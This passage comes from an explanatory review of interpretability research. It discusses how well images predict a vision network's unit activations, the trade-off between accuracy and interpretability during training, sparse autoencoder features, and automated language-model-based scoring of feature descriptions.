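In effect, the score tests step 2 using how similar images look to a viewer, not how close their pixel values are. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel mainly used photographs as references, and the average score ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91 across 835 networks. So photographs that resemble a unit's most activating ones usually activate it more than photographs that resemble its least activating ones, even in networks that tiny pixel changes can easily fool. As in the human experiments, this applies mainly to the extremes of a unit's activation.

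More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The same trade-off appeared during the training of a single ResNet-50, whose score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to interpret. Steeper slopes seem a less likely explanation. Khromov and Singh found that a ResNet-50's slopes grow during training, but the slopes presumably grew during the first pass too, when the score was rising.

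Researchers increasingly study directions in a layer's activations instead of single units, in the hope that each direction represents one feature. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues applied their score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on a vision network and found no systematic difference between the learned features and the original units. If superposition were the main reason units are hard to predict, the learned features would probably have done better, but the autoencoders may have separated the features poorly.

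Other work on learned directions addresses somewhat different questions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows optimized inputs for directions that represent concepts such as parts of a chainsaw, next to the image segments that activate them most, and reports that the two agree, based on visual inspection. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automated measures of how clear a feature's examples are and whether they mix several meanings, and compares these measures with people's judgments. However, a feature with clear examples can still respond to many photographs that look nothing like them.

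Automated tests that use text come closer to Borowski and colleagues' question because they test predictions directly. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a language model typically describes a feature from its activations, and a prediction task then measures how good the description is. One such system made the scoring about 150 times cheaper, partly by asking only whether the feature is active on a given example. But these predictions are based on a written description of the feature's activations, so a good score doesn't show that an optimized input would have led to the same prediction.
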